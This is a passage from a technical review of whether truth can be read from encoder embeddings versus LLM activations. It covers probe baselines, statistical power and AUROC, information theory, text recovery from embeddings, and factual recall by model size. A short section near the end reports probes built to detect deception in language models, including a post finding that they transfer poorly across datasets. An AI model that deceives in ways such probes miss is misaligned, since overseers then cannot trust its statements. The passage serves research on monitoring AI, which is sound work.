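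But BERT was pretrained on a great deal of text before anyone trained a probe on it, so it may have learned some of the facts in the statements. It is therefore not a text floor in Garg's sense, and the calculation measures the LLMs' improvement over BERT rather than over wording alone.

### Nested baselines

When no single baseline is the obvious choice, Garg recommends a nested series, in which each baseline includes everything in the one before. One example uses Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A probe on its activations predicts whether a square is black, white or empty with 89% accuracy.

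Garg's first baseline uses only the move number and the square's position, and reaches 62%. The second adds details of recent moves and reaches 66%. The third adds which player placed each disc, but not which discs later changed color, and reaches 80%. Against these baselines, the probe's normalized scores are 0.72, 0.68 and 0.45. All three scores are correct, but the last is the most relevant to whether the model tracks color changes, because it leaves out what anyone could infer from the placement of the discs.

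A natural series of tests for truth starts with wording, then moves to embeddings, then to activations. Suppose a word-pattern classifier scores 55% on a set of statements, a probe on embeddings 75%, and a probe on activations 85%.

| Probe | Normalized score, wording as floor | Normalized score, embeddings as floor |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, 75% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Activations, 85% | 0.67 | 0.40 |

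The activations cover 0.40 of the available distance if the embeddings measure only wording. That would be true if the encoder gained its 20 points from cues that the word-pattern classifier missed, such as a confident tone. But the encoder may have learned facts, such as that Oranjestad is in Aruba. The LLM probably learned these facts too, and subtracting the encoder's score removes the credit for them. The more such facts the encoder has learned, the more this baseline underestimates how much information about truth the activations contain, because it measures only what they add to the embeddings.

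We can calculate normalized scores from Namjoo and colleagues' results on ordinary facts, using their six-feature wording classifier as the floor. The score is 0.13 for the similarity encoder BGE-large and 0.11 for the average of the six LLMs. With so few pairs, neither kind of vector is clearly better than the wording classifier.

Subtracting one score from another can also miss information that only one kind of vector contains. If a probe on embeddings and a probe on activations each label 75% of the statements correctly, but not the same 75%, the difference between their scores is zero. Conditional probing avoids this by training one probe on the two vectors joined together and measuring how much it improves on embeddings alone. Garg describes this method and divides the improvement by the headroom to get a second normalized score. With ideal classifiers and unlimited data, this score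 is never lower than the first. The two are equal when the activations retain everything relevant in the embeddings.

### Word overlap in PARALLAX

The broadest criticism of the published scores is *PARALLAX* (2026). Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 methods of detecting LLM errors, most of which use activations, on six test sets. They used Llama-3.3-70B as the main model and also ran a few of the methods on 11 other LLMs.

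They argue that four of the six sets give the answer away because the prompt contains a correct answer and a false one. To measure this, they compute the word overlap between the two:

$$s = \cos\big(\mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{false}}),\ \mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $r_{\text{false}}$ is the false answer, $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer, and tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily. This score has an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that a probe with a similar AUROC on the same data may be detecting differences in wording.

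Their most direct evidence is a test of DRIFT, their own probe, which uses the differences between activations at four layers. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers but fell to 0.62 when the LLM wrote its own answers to the questions. SAPLMA, the method from the 2023 experiment, scored only 0.54 on the prepared answers, so the cues did not help every probe.

However, the word-overlap score requires a reference answer, so it is not a text floor. Suppose the question is which country Oranjestad is in, and the reference answer is "Aruba". A correct answer of "Aruba" overlaps with it completely, and a false answer of "Cuba" doesn't overlap at all. Scoring these answers against the reference gives a perfect AUROC of 1, even though nothing in the wording of "Oranjestad is a city in Cuba" shows that it is false. A probe that receives one statement at a time, as in the 2023 experiment,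 has no reference to compare the statement with.

In HaluEval, the length of a single answer is a cue that a classifier could find. The word-overlap score doesn't measure length, and a high score on another test set would not mean that its individual answers contained such a cue.

### Answers that LLMs write freely

For the other two test sets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that LLMs wrote the answers freely, so word overlap scores no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.5). On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT both reach 0.91, and the researchers take this as a genuine signal from the activations. On RAGTruth, they report that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57.

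The paper's results table does not fully support this account. It lists a word-overlap AUROC of 0.77 for HaluBench but none for RAGTruth. Two methods also have RAGTruth scores outside the stated range, at 0.78 and 0.39.

Most of HaluBench was not freely written either. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, built it from about 15,000 examples, of which 10,000 come from HaluEval, 4,000 from four other datasets and only 900 from RAGTruth. For half of the 4,000, they had GPT-4o subtly change a correct answer to make it wrong. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu's 500 examples are a random sample, about two-thirds come from HaluEval. False answers in HaluEval are usually much longer than true ones, so length may explain much of the 0.91.

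The near-chance results are also atypical for RAGTruth, a dataset of LLM responses based on supplied documents. Rathmayr and colleagues reached AUROCs of nearly 0.9 on it with linear probes trained on 15,090 responses, and 0.73 to 0.80 in cross-validation with 5,000. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had only 400 responses, so the low scores in PARALLAX could come from too little training data.

Freely written answers contain wording cues too. A correct answer can be phrased in many ways, so it may share no more words with a reference answer than a false one does. The word-overlap score would then fail to separate correct answers from false ones, but a classifier trained on the answers themselves could still do so. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Llama and Mistral models answered questions from three datasets, and answer length alone predicted whether an answer was wrong with an AUROC of 0.64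 to 0.73.

On RAGTruth, Rathmayr and colleagues found that response length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664. The AUROC was 0.712 for question answering but close to 0.5 for the other two tasks, summarizing and turning data into text. Their best activation probe does not depend much on length, since its AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 when they limited the comparison to responses of similar length.

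They also ran two text encoders that two of them, Kovács and Recski, had fine-tuned earlier to find unsupported passages in a response. These reached AUROCs of 0.840 and 0.864, not far below the activation probes. The encoders are pretrained language models and read the source documents along with the response, so neither is a text floor. Averaging the better encoder's score with that of the best activation probe raised the AUROC to 0.924, so each must have detected errors that the other missed.

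## What a near-chance result shows and does not show

The view that embeddings encode meaning but not truth is based largely on one result, BERT's average accuracy of 54.3% in the 2023 experiment. Drawing that conclusion requires assuming that 54.3% is no better than guessing, and that if a probe does no better than guessing, the vectors contain no information about truth. The first assumption is probably false for this experiment, and the second is false in general.

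### Is 54.3% the same as guessing?

A classifier that guesses at $n$ independent statements will rarely score exactly 50%. Its accuracy typically misses 50% by about one standard error, which is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

For random guessing on the 6,084 statements, the standard error is 0.64 percentage points. BERT's average is 4.3 points above 50%, or 6.8 standard errors, and guessing would almost never score that high. BERT also scored above 50% on all six topics, which would happen by guessing about once in 64 attempts.

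The formula treats every statement as a separate trial, but many statements share a subject or a template. Azaria and Mitchell took their companies from the top 200 of the Forbes list and wrote 1,200 statements about them, an average of at least six per company. If a probe happens to suit one template, it gets many statements right at once, and the 6,084 statements then provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose the statements fall into groups of $m$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between a probe's success on one statement and its success on another in the same group. The standard error grows by a factor of

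$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With groups of 300, a correlation of 0.04 within groups is enough to reduce BERT's lead over 50% to less than two standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is the usual reference for standard errors that account for such grouping. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing LLM test results, reports that these can be more than three times as large as standard errors that ignore grouping. A threefold increase would leave BERT 2.3 standard errors above 50%.

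The correlation can also be negative. A probe that used only the company's name would give the same answer for a true statement about the company and its false version, so it would get exactly one of the two right. Its accuracy would stay closer to 50% than the accuracy of random guessing.

The scores by topic offer a rough check on whether the probe's errors were independent. If they were, the six scores should have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, which they do. If grouping had tripled the standard errors, the standard deviation would probably be nearer five points. Treating each topic as a single observation gives a 95% interval of 52.6% to 56.0% for BERT's average. The check is limited because any two of the six probes shared four of their five training topics, and because six scores give only a rough estimate of the spread. Still, BERT's probe most likely picked up a weak but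 real signal.

That something may not have been truth. To make a false statement, Azaria and Mitchell drew a value and redrew it if it was correct, which makes common values rarer in false statements than in true ones. Suppose 40% of the companies are headquartered in the United States and no other country has more than 1%. Then 40% of the true statements about headquarters name the United States, but only about 24% of the false ones do, because a false statement about an American company never names it. A classifier that answered "true" whenever it saw "United States" and "false" otherwise would be right about 58% of the time. If an embedding reflects how common a name is, a classifier could use the same cue on a new topic.

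The second test, on 245 sentences written by OPT, is much less precise. BERT's accuracy was 51.2%, with a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% interval of about 45% to 57%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this kind of interval, which assumes a bell curve, for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. But the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, gives almost the same range when accuracy is this close to 50%.

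The range includes both 50% and the 54.3% from the main dataset. If a probe's true accuracy were 55%, a test of this size would show a significant difference from chance only about a third of the time. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 54.3% from chance four times out of five would take just over 1,000 independent sentences.

### A signal that accuracy misses

On the same 245 sentences, BERT's AUROC was 0.599. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, use a standard result for how much the AUROC of random scores varies. With $n_+$ true and $n_-$ false sentences, its standard deviation is

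$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}}$$

Here 119 sentences are true and 126 are false, so $\sigma_0$ is 0.037 and BERT's AUROC is 2.7 standard deviations above 0.5. Although the probe's accuracy looks like guessing, it probably ranks true sentences above false ones more often than chance would.

A badly placed cut-off is enough to explain the difference. Suppose the probe's scores for true and for false sentences follow two bell curves of equal width, with centers $s$ standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$ and the best possible accuracy is $\Phi(s/2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. An AUROC of 0.599 corresponds to $s \approx 0.35$ and a best accuracy of 57.0%. Azaria and Mitchell got 57.1% after tuning the cut-off. If the cut-off lies two standard deviations below the midpoint between the curves, accuracy drops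 to 51.0%, close to the 51.2% they got without tuning.

The 57.1% result is weak evidence on its own. It comes from roughly 170 sentences, so its confidence interval runs from just under 50% to about 64%. The reproduction found a similar AUROC, but it used the same sentences, so it doesn't count as a second sample. Averaging over 14 training runs evens out differences between probes but doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which sentences were tested. Hai and Li found that when researchers treat five reruns on one dataset as independent, a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 22% to 37% of the time.

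An AUROC of 0.599 also leaves open what kind of signal the probe found. It could be a faint signal in every sentence or a clear one in a few. Hai and Li work out the second case for texts of which only a fraction $\alpha$ contain any evidence about the label. If that evidence is very clear, the best possible AUROC is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\alpha(2-\alpha)}{2}$$

which is 0.595 when $\alpha$ is 0.1. In the same way, a probe that recognized 8.7% of the 6,084 statements and guessed at the rest would average 54.3%. BERT's scores are therefore what one would expect from an encoder that had learned few of the facts but represented their truth clearly. Scores broken down by how well known each fact is could test this, but Azaria and Mitchell did not report any for BERT.

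### Scores below chance

A classifier needs as much information to score far below 50% as to score far above it. A score far below 50% usually means that a cue reversed between training and testing. For example, Garg's word-pattern classifier learned from "larger than" statements and then got every "smaller than" statement wrong. Similarly, if common names were associated with true statements in five topics and with false statements in a sixth, a probe trained on the five that relied on those names would score below 50% on the sixth.

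Reversals on some templates can also cancel out above-chance scores on others. A probe that scores 65% on one template and 35% on another averages 50%, even though it detects a difference between true and false statements in both. BERT scored above 50% on every topic, so no reversal dominated a whole topic, but the published scores don't show whether it scored below 50% on some templates within a topic.

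Flipping the probe's answers would fix this, but knowing to flip them requires labeled statements from the new topic. A score of 20% on new statements is therefore evidence of a signal, but not of a working truth detector. When the floor is well below chance, Garg reports the probe's raw score instead of a normalized one.

Researchers can also get the chance level wrong. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tested a probe on matched pairs whose correct answers were opposite, and at first counted a pair as a success only if the probe got both right. Two independent guesses would both be right 25% of the time. But a probe that always gives opposite answers to the two items will succeed on half the pairs without any information. In a simulation of such a probe, a test against 25% gave a false positive every time. Sion switched to scoring each item separately against 50%. The same mistake is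 possible with any test that pairs a true statement with its false near-copy.

### Information that is present in principle

Suppose, though, that BERT's probe had scored exactly 50% on a million statements. Whether its vectors would then contain no information about truth depends on what "information" means. The standard measure is mutual information. For a label $T$ (true or false) and an embedding $v$, it is

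$$I(T; v) = H(T) - H(T \mid v), \qquad H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, which is 1 bit if half the statements are true. $H(T \mid v)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who sees the vector, has unlimited computing power and knows exactly which vectors go with which labels.

Measured by mutual information, an encoder that gives each text its own vector loses nothing. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove this in two steps in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Processing a sentence cannot add information about a label, so the vector contains at most as much as the sentence. If no two sentences share a vector, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vector, so the vector also contains at least as much. Given the current facts, the wording of a statement such as "Oranjestad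 is a city in Aruba" determines whether it is true. Its embedding therefore does too, and the mutual information between the embedding and the truth label is the full 1 bit.

The same would hold for an encoder with random weights, or for a list of statements with serial numbers. Mutual information is therefore useless for comparing BERT with an LLM, since it would be at its maximum for both.

The proof requires different texts to have different vectors, but pooling could in theory give them the same one. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, looked for texts whose tokens have quite different vectors but nearly the same average. They found that this mostly doesn't happen in modern encoders, and that contrastive training tends to make it rarer than in the backbone. For generative LLMs, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and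 Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts give different last-token vectors with probability 1, both at random initialization and after ordinary training. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts that shared a vector. Someone could still force a collision, for example by giving two words identical starting vectors.

A probe can only ever establish a minimum for the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues write this as

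$$I(T; v) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid v)$$

where $H_q(T \mid v)$ is the probe's average loss on the labels, in bits. A good probe has a low loss and proves that the vectors contain a lot. A useless probe has a loss of about 1 bit and proves only that they contain at least zero.

Even comparisons between two sets of vectors can mislead. Pimentel and colleagues predicted each word's part of speech from BERT's vectors and from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information, because they reflect both the word and its context. But in six of eleven languages, the estimated information was lower for BERT. The researchers attribute this to limited training data.

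### Recovering a text from its embedding

Researchers have decoded short texts from their embeddings with considerable success, though distinct vectors alone would not guarantee this. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained one model to guess a text from its embedding and a second to improve the guess. The second model receives the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. It writes a corrected text, which the encoder embeds, and the process repeats.

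"Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text" reports recovering 92% of 32-token passages word for word from their GTR-base embeddings, using up to 50 rounds of correction and a search over several candidates at each round. The first guess alone recovered none. For OpenAI's ada-002 encoder, the rate was 60.9% for passages of about 32 tokens and 8.0% for passages of about 81. Most of the statements in the 2023 dataset are about 32 tokens or shorter.

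Texts can also be recovered from the embeddings of newer commercial encoders. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalization, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They recovered at most 14.8% of any type of text from GTR-base, far below the 92% that Morris and colleagues recovered from the same encoder. But Elaasar and Lopes used different texts and allowed only five rounds of correction, with no wider search. A low recovery rate, like a low probe score, can therefore result from the method or the texts as well as from the embeddings. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, recover the main content of texts without training a separate model for each encoder.

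None of these studies is about truth, but a statement recovered from its embedding can be fact-checked. Suppose someone could recover 92% of the 245 sentences from their embeddings. If they labeled those sentences with GPT-4, which agreed with the human judges 84.4% of the time, and guessed the rest at random, they would label about 82% correctly. They would have used only the embedding of each sentence, and their score would be close to the 83.0% that Llama-2's activations reached on the six topics. But it would be odd to credit the encoder, because the facts would come from GPT-4.

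### Usable information

What matters for the dispute is how much a reasonably simple classifier can get out of the vectors. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of classifiers one is willing to use, such as all linear probes. The usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(v \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid v), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid v) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[v](T)\big]$$

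Here $f[v](T)$ is the probability that classifier $f$ gives to the correct label after seeing the vector, and "inf" means the lowest average loss that any classifier in the set can approach. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest loss for classifiers that do not see the vector. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an intercepted coded message. It has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with enough computation could break the code, but it has almost no usable information for a reader without the key. Decrypting the message raises the usable information, although it cannot raise the mutual information. A network's layers can likewise make information more usable, so whether a statement is true can be easier to read from a middle layer than from the statement's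 words.

The additive embedding discussed earlier, a city vector plus a country vector, gives an exact example. Pairing Oranjestad and Havana with Aruba and Cuba produces two true and two false statements. If their four embeddings differ, the embedding determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But every linear probe gives the two true statements the same total score as the two false ones, so logistic regression can do no better than assign each statement a probability of 0.5. Its loss is then 1 bit, and the usable information for linear probes is zero. A small neural network could fit all four labels, so the usable information for such networks would be 1 bit.

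Usable information is still a more generous standard than the 2023 test because it assumes the best classifier in the set for the statements in question. The 2023 classifier had to learn from other topics, and its brief training might have missed a signal. A near-chance score is therefore evidence about the embeddings, the classifier and the training data together.

### OPT failed the same way when asked

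The 2023 study shows that a model can score near chance and still contain information about whether statements are true. OPT-6.7b averaged 53.7% with few-shot prompting, slightly less than BERT's probe, but a probe on layer 20 of OPT averaged 71.0%. The inference that people make about BERT, from a near-chance score to missing information, would therefore be wrong for OPT.

The contrast between prompting and probing is just as clear on the 245 sentences that OPT wrote. Prompting gave an AUROC of 0.485 with three examples and 0.482 with five, so even its ranking of the sentences was no better than random. The probe on layer 28 reached 0.761. The probe therefore detected something in the network's activations that the prompts did not bring out.

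The two failures are of different kinds. Prompting can fail because OPT misinterprets the task or answers in the wrong form, as LLMs from 2022 often did. BERT's classifier was trained on thousands of labeled vectors, so it had a better chance of finding a signal. OPT's case therefore doesn't make a hidden signal in BERT likely, but it does show that one readout can perform near chance even when another can easily recover the information.

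### What would make a null result convincing

BERT's low score is still a reason not to expect this classifier to detect false statements on new topics from these embeddings. To support a broader claim, researchers would have to show that their method would have found a signal if there had been one.

A positive control tests whether the same method can find something that is known to be there. For example, Sion gave the LLM Gemma-4-31B small puzzles in which it had to choose between two branches, and tested whether its activations also contained information about the branch it did not choose. The first probe got both members of a pair right in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with about 2.8% for guessing. Later checks showed that a probe of this design could not reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt, so its failure provided little evidence about the LLM.

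Sion then redesigned the puzzles and added a control. The probe had to identify the first step of the chosen branch, out of twelve candidates, at least 80% of the time before Sion would trust any result about the unchosen branch. It did so only 39.9% of the time. It scored 47.9% on the unchosen branch, where chance was 50%, but Sion called this inconclusive because the control had failed. Reading layer 40 instead of layer 56 raised the control score to 75.2%, and more training puzzles raised it to 88.6%.

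With a working probe, accuracy on the unchosen branch was 52.1%, with an interval of 48.0% to 55.7%. This null result is much more informative than the first, but it did not hold when Sion changed the order of the rules in the prompt: the probe then scored 70.3% on the unchosen branch.

Azaria and Mitchell report no positive control for BERT. An easy control, such as predicting a statement's topic, would show only that the software works. A better control would be about as hard as predicting truth. Researchers could train a copy of BERT on the facts until it reliably completed the statements correctly, then check whether the classifier on its embeddings improved. If accuracy stayed near 54%, the classifier or the pooling would be a likely cause.

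It also helps to try several types of probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing probe available because it gives the highest minimum estimate of the information in the representation. For BERT, a good test would include at least a linear probe, a tuned network and more than one way of pooling.

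More test data narrows the interval, but researchers also need to say in advance how small an effect would still matter. Hai and Li derive how much data a test needs to detect an effect of a given size, and recommend reporting a null result as "underpowered" if the test had less data than that. A test of AUROC on 245 sentences would miss a perfectly clear signal more often than not if fewer than about 6% of the sentences contained it.

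An equivalence test can then show whether the effect is too small to matter, usually by checking that the whole 90% interval lies within a range chosen beforehand. Suppose anything from 45% to 55% counts as practically chance. BERT's interval on the main dataset is 53.3% to 55.4% if the statements are independent, so it fails narrowly. On the 245 sentences the interval is 45.9% to 56.4%, which also fails. Both would pass with a range of 40% to 60%, so BERT's accuracy is close to chance only by the looser standard. Even a pass would show only that this probe's accuracy is close to chance at this cut-off.

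The table applies these points to conclusions that people might draw from BERT's scores.

| Conclusion | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's probe did no better than guessing on the six topics | No | The average is probably a few points above 50% |
| The small lead over guessing shows that BERT encodes truth | No | Common names or other wording cues could produce it |
| This probe on BERT is a poor truth detector for new topics | Yes | Accuracy was 52% to 56% on every topic |
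| The same type of classifier labels these statements better from LLM activations | Yes | The gap is 17 to 29 points on average, and the reproduction found it again |
| BERT's embeddings contain no information about truth | No | Distinct vectors keep everything in the text, and a probe gives only a minimum |
| No simple classifier could do much better on BERT's embeddings | No | There was one type of classifier, with no tuning and no reported positive control |
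| BERT had not learned the facts | No | The facts could be in the network but hard to read from its embeddings |
| Encoders trained for similarity would also score near chance | No | The experiment did not include any |

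## What else differs between an encoder and an LLM

In the 2023 experiment, BERT's probe trailed the best probes on LLM activations by 17 to 29 points. But BERT is older and much smaller than OPT-6.7b or Llama-2-7b, has narrower vectors, and was trained on less text and a different task. Azaria and Mitchell also tried several layers of each LLM but only one kind of BERT vector. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

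Contrastive training cannot have caused it, because BERT had none. To find out whether contrastive training discards information about truth, researchers would need to compare an LLM with an encoder that differs from it in little besides that training.

### Two LLMs of the same size

OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b have almost the same number of parameters. Both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, and both learned by predicting the next token. Azaria and Mitchell gave them the same statements and read the last token of each. Even so, Llama-2's best layer averaged 83.0%, compared with 71.0% for OPT's best layer.

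Size, width, pooling and training objective cannot explain these 12 points. The main remaining difference is that Meta trained Llama-2 later and on much more text. Two models of the same kind can therefore differ widely in probe accuracy, and part of BERT's deficit may have the same cause.

### How many facts each model has learned

If a model never learned where Oranjestad is, no probe can find that fact in its vectors. In *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) measured factual recall with a test that works for both BERT and LLMs. For each of 7,731 facts, they wrote one statement per candidate answer, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu". A model recalls the fact if it gives the true statement the highest probability. An LLM gives a sentence a probability by predicting each token from the ones before it. BERT doesn't work this way, so they hid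 the sentence's tokens in turn and added up the log-probabilities BERT gave to the hidden tokens.

Recall scores allow a rough prediction of probe accuracy. Suppose a model has learned a share $k$ of the facts and guesses at the rest. If its recall score is $r$ and guessing alone would score $c$, then

$$k = \frac{r - c}{1 - c}$$

A probe that labels every learned fact correctly and guesses the rest has an expected accuracy of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{k}{2}$. In BEAR, $c$ is 4.7%.

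| | Parameters | Recall in BEAR (%) | Predicted probe accuracy (%) | Actual accuracy in 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 million | 18.4 | 57.2 | 54.3 |
| OPT-6.7b | 6.7 billion | 43.8 | 70.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama-2-7b | 7 billion | 62.4 | 80.3 | 83.0 |

The predictions come within three points of the actual scores and reproduce about four-fifths of each LLM's lead over BERT. They assume that all three models represent truth equally well for the facts they have learned. Azaria and Mitchell did not specify their version of BERT, but this matters little because BERT-large recalls only 19.9%.

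Three models are too few to establish the explanation, and the close fit may be partly luck. The facts in BEAR come from Wikidata, not from the 2023 statements, and picking one answer out of about two dozen is harder than judging a single statement. The scores by topic fit the explanation less well. Llama-2 did best on cities, with 92.2%. BERT probably learned more about well-known cities than about most other subjects, but it scored only 53.6% on cities.

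BERT's low recall does not seem to come from its training task. Wiland and colleagues found that models trained to fill in hidden words recall slightly more facts than generative models of the same size. BERT-base recalls 18.4%, compared with 16.4% for the 125-million-parameter version of OPT. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) repeats the test on newer models. ModernBERT-large, with 335 million parameters, recalls 22.0% of the facts, and Qwen3.5-0.8B, a generative model more than twice as large, recalls 21.6%. The much larger Llama-3.1-8B recalls 62.2%.

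Knowledge may be necessary for a truth probe to work, but it is not sufficient. In the small transformer that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, memorization came long before a probe could separate true statements from false ones. When they trained it only on true texts, the separation never appeared. A model can therefore complete statements correctly even when a linear probe cannot separate true from false in its activations.

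### Size and training text

Size and training text both affect how much a model recalls. In BEAR, Google's Gemma-2b scores 51.5%, more than OPT-30b (47.9%), which has 15 times as many parameters. XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual relative of BERT, scores 14.3%, less than the smaller RoBERTa-large (21.5%). Wiland and colleagues suspect that the multilingual training text is the reason, because the test focuses on names in English.

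Size matters because a model cannot work out most facts from other facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of an organization's founding year. If the year lies between 1500 and 2025, storing it takes about nine bits, and reasoning cannot reduce that much further. The number of such facts a model retains rises roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count.

Researchers can separate the effect of model size from that of training text by training models of several sizes on the same data, as *LMEnt* (2025) does with Wikipedia. The larger models were better at learning associations between names that often appear together. On questions about such names, the LMEnt models also matched Pythia and OLMo-1B, two general-purpose LLMs, with about a hundredth of the computing power. All the models did worse on rare facts. A small encoder might therefore do reasonably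 well on famous cities and near chance on obscure ones, and an average over all the statements would hide this difference.

Truth probes also tend to work better on larger models. Marks and Tegmark found that probes on Llama-2-13B and 70B transferred better to new kinds of statement than probes on the 7B version. Differences in how the models represent number comparisons may explain this. In the 7B model, statements cluster by surface features such as the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separate, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70B model, they separate along the same direction for both comparisons.

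In *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*, Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) found that the AUROC of probes that detect deception rose by about 5% for each tenfold increase in model size, across 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. OPT-6.7b is about 61 times as large as BERT-base, which equals 1.8 tenfold increases. If 5% means five points of AUROC, and if the trend extends to smaller models and to plain statements, size would account for about nine points of the 16-point gap between the two models on the sentences that OPT generated (0.599 against 0.761).

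A probe that scores higher on data like its training data does not necessarily generalize better. A LessWrong post, *cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, reports AUROCs of 0.863, 0.908 and 0.936 for Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters when the training and test examples came from the same dataset. When they came from different datasets, the average AUROC across all models tested was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

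A model doesn't always need to be large to encode truth, either. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained transformers smaller than BERT, with two to nine layers and only 256 numbers per token, on ordinary English statements, one type of fact at a time. By the end of training, the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. The conditions were favorable, because each text joined two statements that were both true or both false, and the models had memorized the facts.

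### Width, pooling and choice of layer

A BERT vector has 768 or 1,024 numbers and the LLM vectors have 4,096, which makes it easier to fit training data. For points in general position, a linear probe can usually fit even random labels if there are fewer than about two points per weight. The limit is about 8,200 statements for 4,096 numbers and about 1,540 for 768. Azaria and Mitchell trained on roughly 5,000, so a linear probe could probably have memorized them from the LLM vectors but not from BERT-base's. Memorizing does not help on a new topic, though, so this advantage may not explain much of the gap.

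No published study appears to have varied the width of the vectors while holding the rest of a truth probe fixed. Narrower vectors can be better for similarity tasks. In *LLM-based Embeddings*, Zhang and colleagues averaged some of the intermediate vectors that attention uses in Qwen3-8B. Each has 1,024 numbers, a quarter as many as the model's usual activations, but averaging them gave better results on average than pooling those activations. A simple way to control for width in a truth probe would be to compress the LLM activations to 768 numbers, without using the labels, and retrain the probe.

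The effect of pooling depends on which tokens carry the information. Suppose two eight-token statements differ only in their last token. In an LLM with one-way attention, only the vectors at that token differ, by an amount $\delta$. The averages then differ by $\delta/8$, and they also include variation from seven tokens that carry no information about whether the statement is true. Averaging is less of a problem in BERT, where every token's vector can depend on the whole sentence.

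The last token is not always the best place to take the vector from. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticize the assumption that an LLM carries information about truth through to the end of a statement. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", they expect that information at "Latvia", the word that completes the claim, and they train a probe that can select among all the tokens. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* (2025) reports that, in LLMs without contrastive training, the vector at an added end marker was worse for clustering texts than the vector at the last real token.

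Choosing a layer can raise a score either by luck or because some layers contain more usable information. Across three LLMs, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) finds that facts are easiest to decode about three-quarters of the way through the network and slightly harder to decode at the last layer. OPT's layer 20 scored 6.5 points higher than its last layer, which is too large a difference to be mostly luck.

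Picking the best layer after seeing the test scores also favors layers that scored well by chance. If five layers are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will exceed the true accuracy by about 1.16 standard errors on average. That is 0.7 percentage points for the 6,084 statements, or a little over two if grouping triples the standard error. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measures the effect on a different task, with 12 layers per model, and finds that it adds 0.1 to 1.9 points.

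Neither effect explains the whole gap, because even OPT's worst layer beat BERT by 10 points. But BERT might also improve if researchers chose its best layer. If it gained 6.5 points, as OPT did, it would reach 61% and trail OPT's best layer by 10 points instead of 17.

### The training objective

Next-word prediction may still reward information about truth more than filling in hidden words does. The strongest evidence would come from comparing models that have learned the same number of facts. Kissling and colleagues paired such models, but to test how well a model's confidence reflects whether its answer is right. In one pair, GPT-2-medium recalled 18.4% of the facts and BERT-base 18.1%. With one measure of confidence, GPT-2-medium had a Brier score of 0.179 and BERT-base 0.276, where lower is better. The other five pairs showed the same pattern.

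The generative models' confidence was therefore more informative at the same recall. Kissling and colleagues think this is mainly because BERT does not define a probability for a whole sentence, so the result may not extend to BERT's vectors. Training truth probes on the same pairs would test directly whether it does.

### Encoders built on generative backbones

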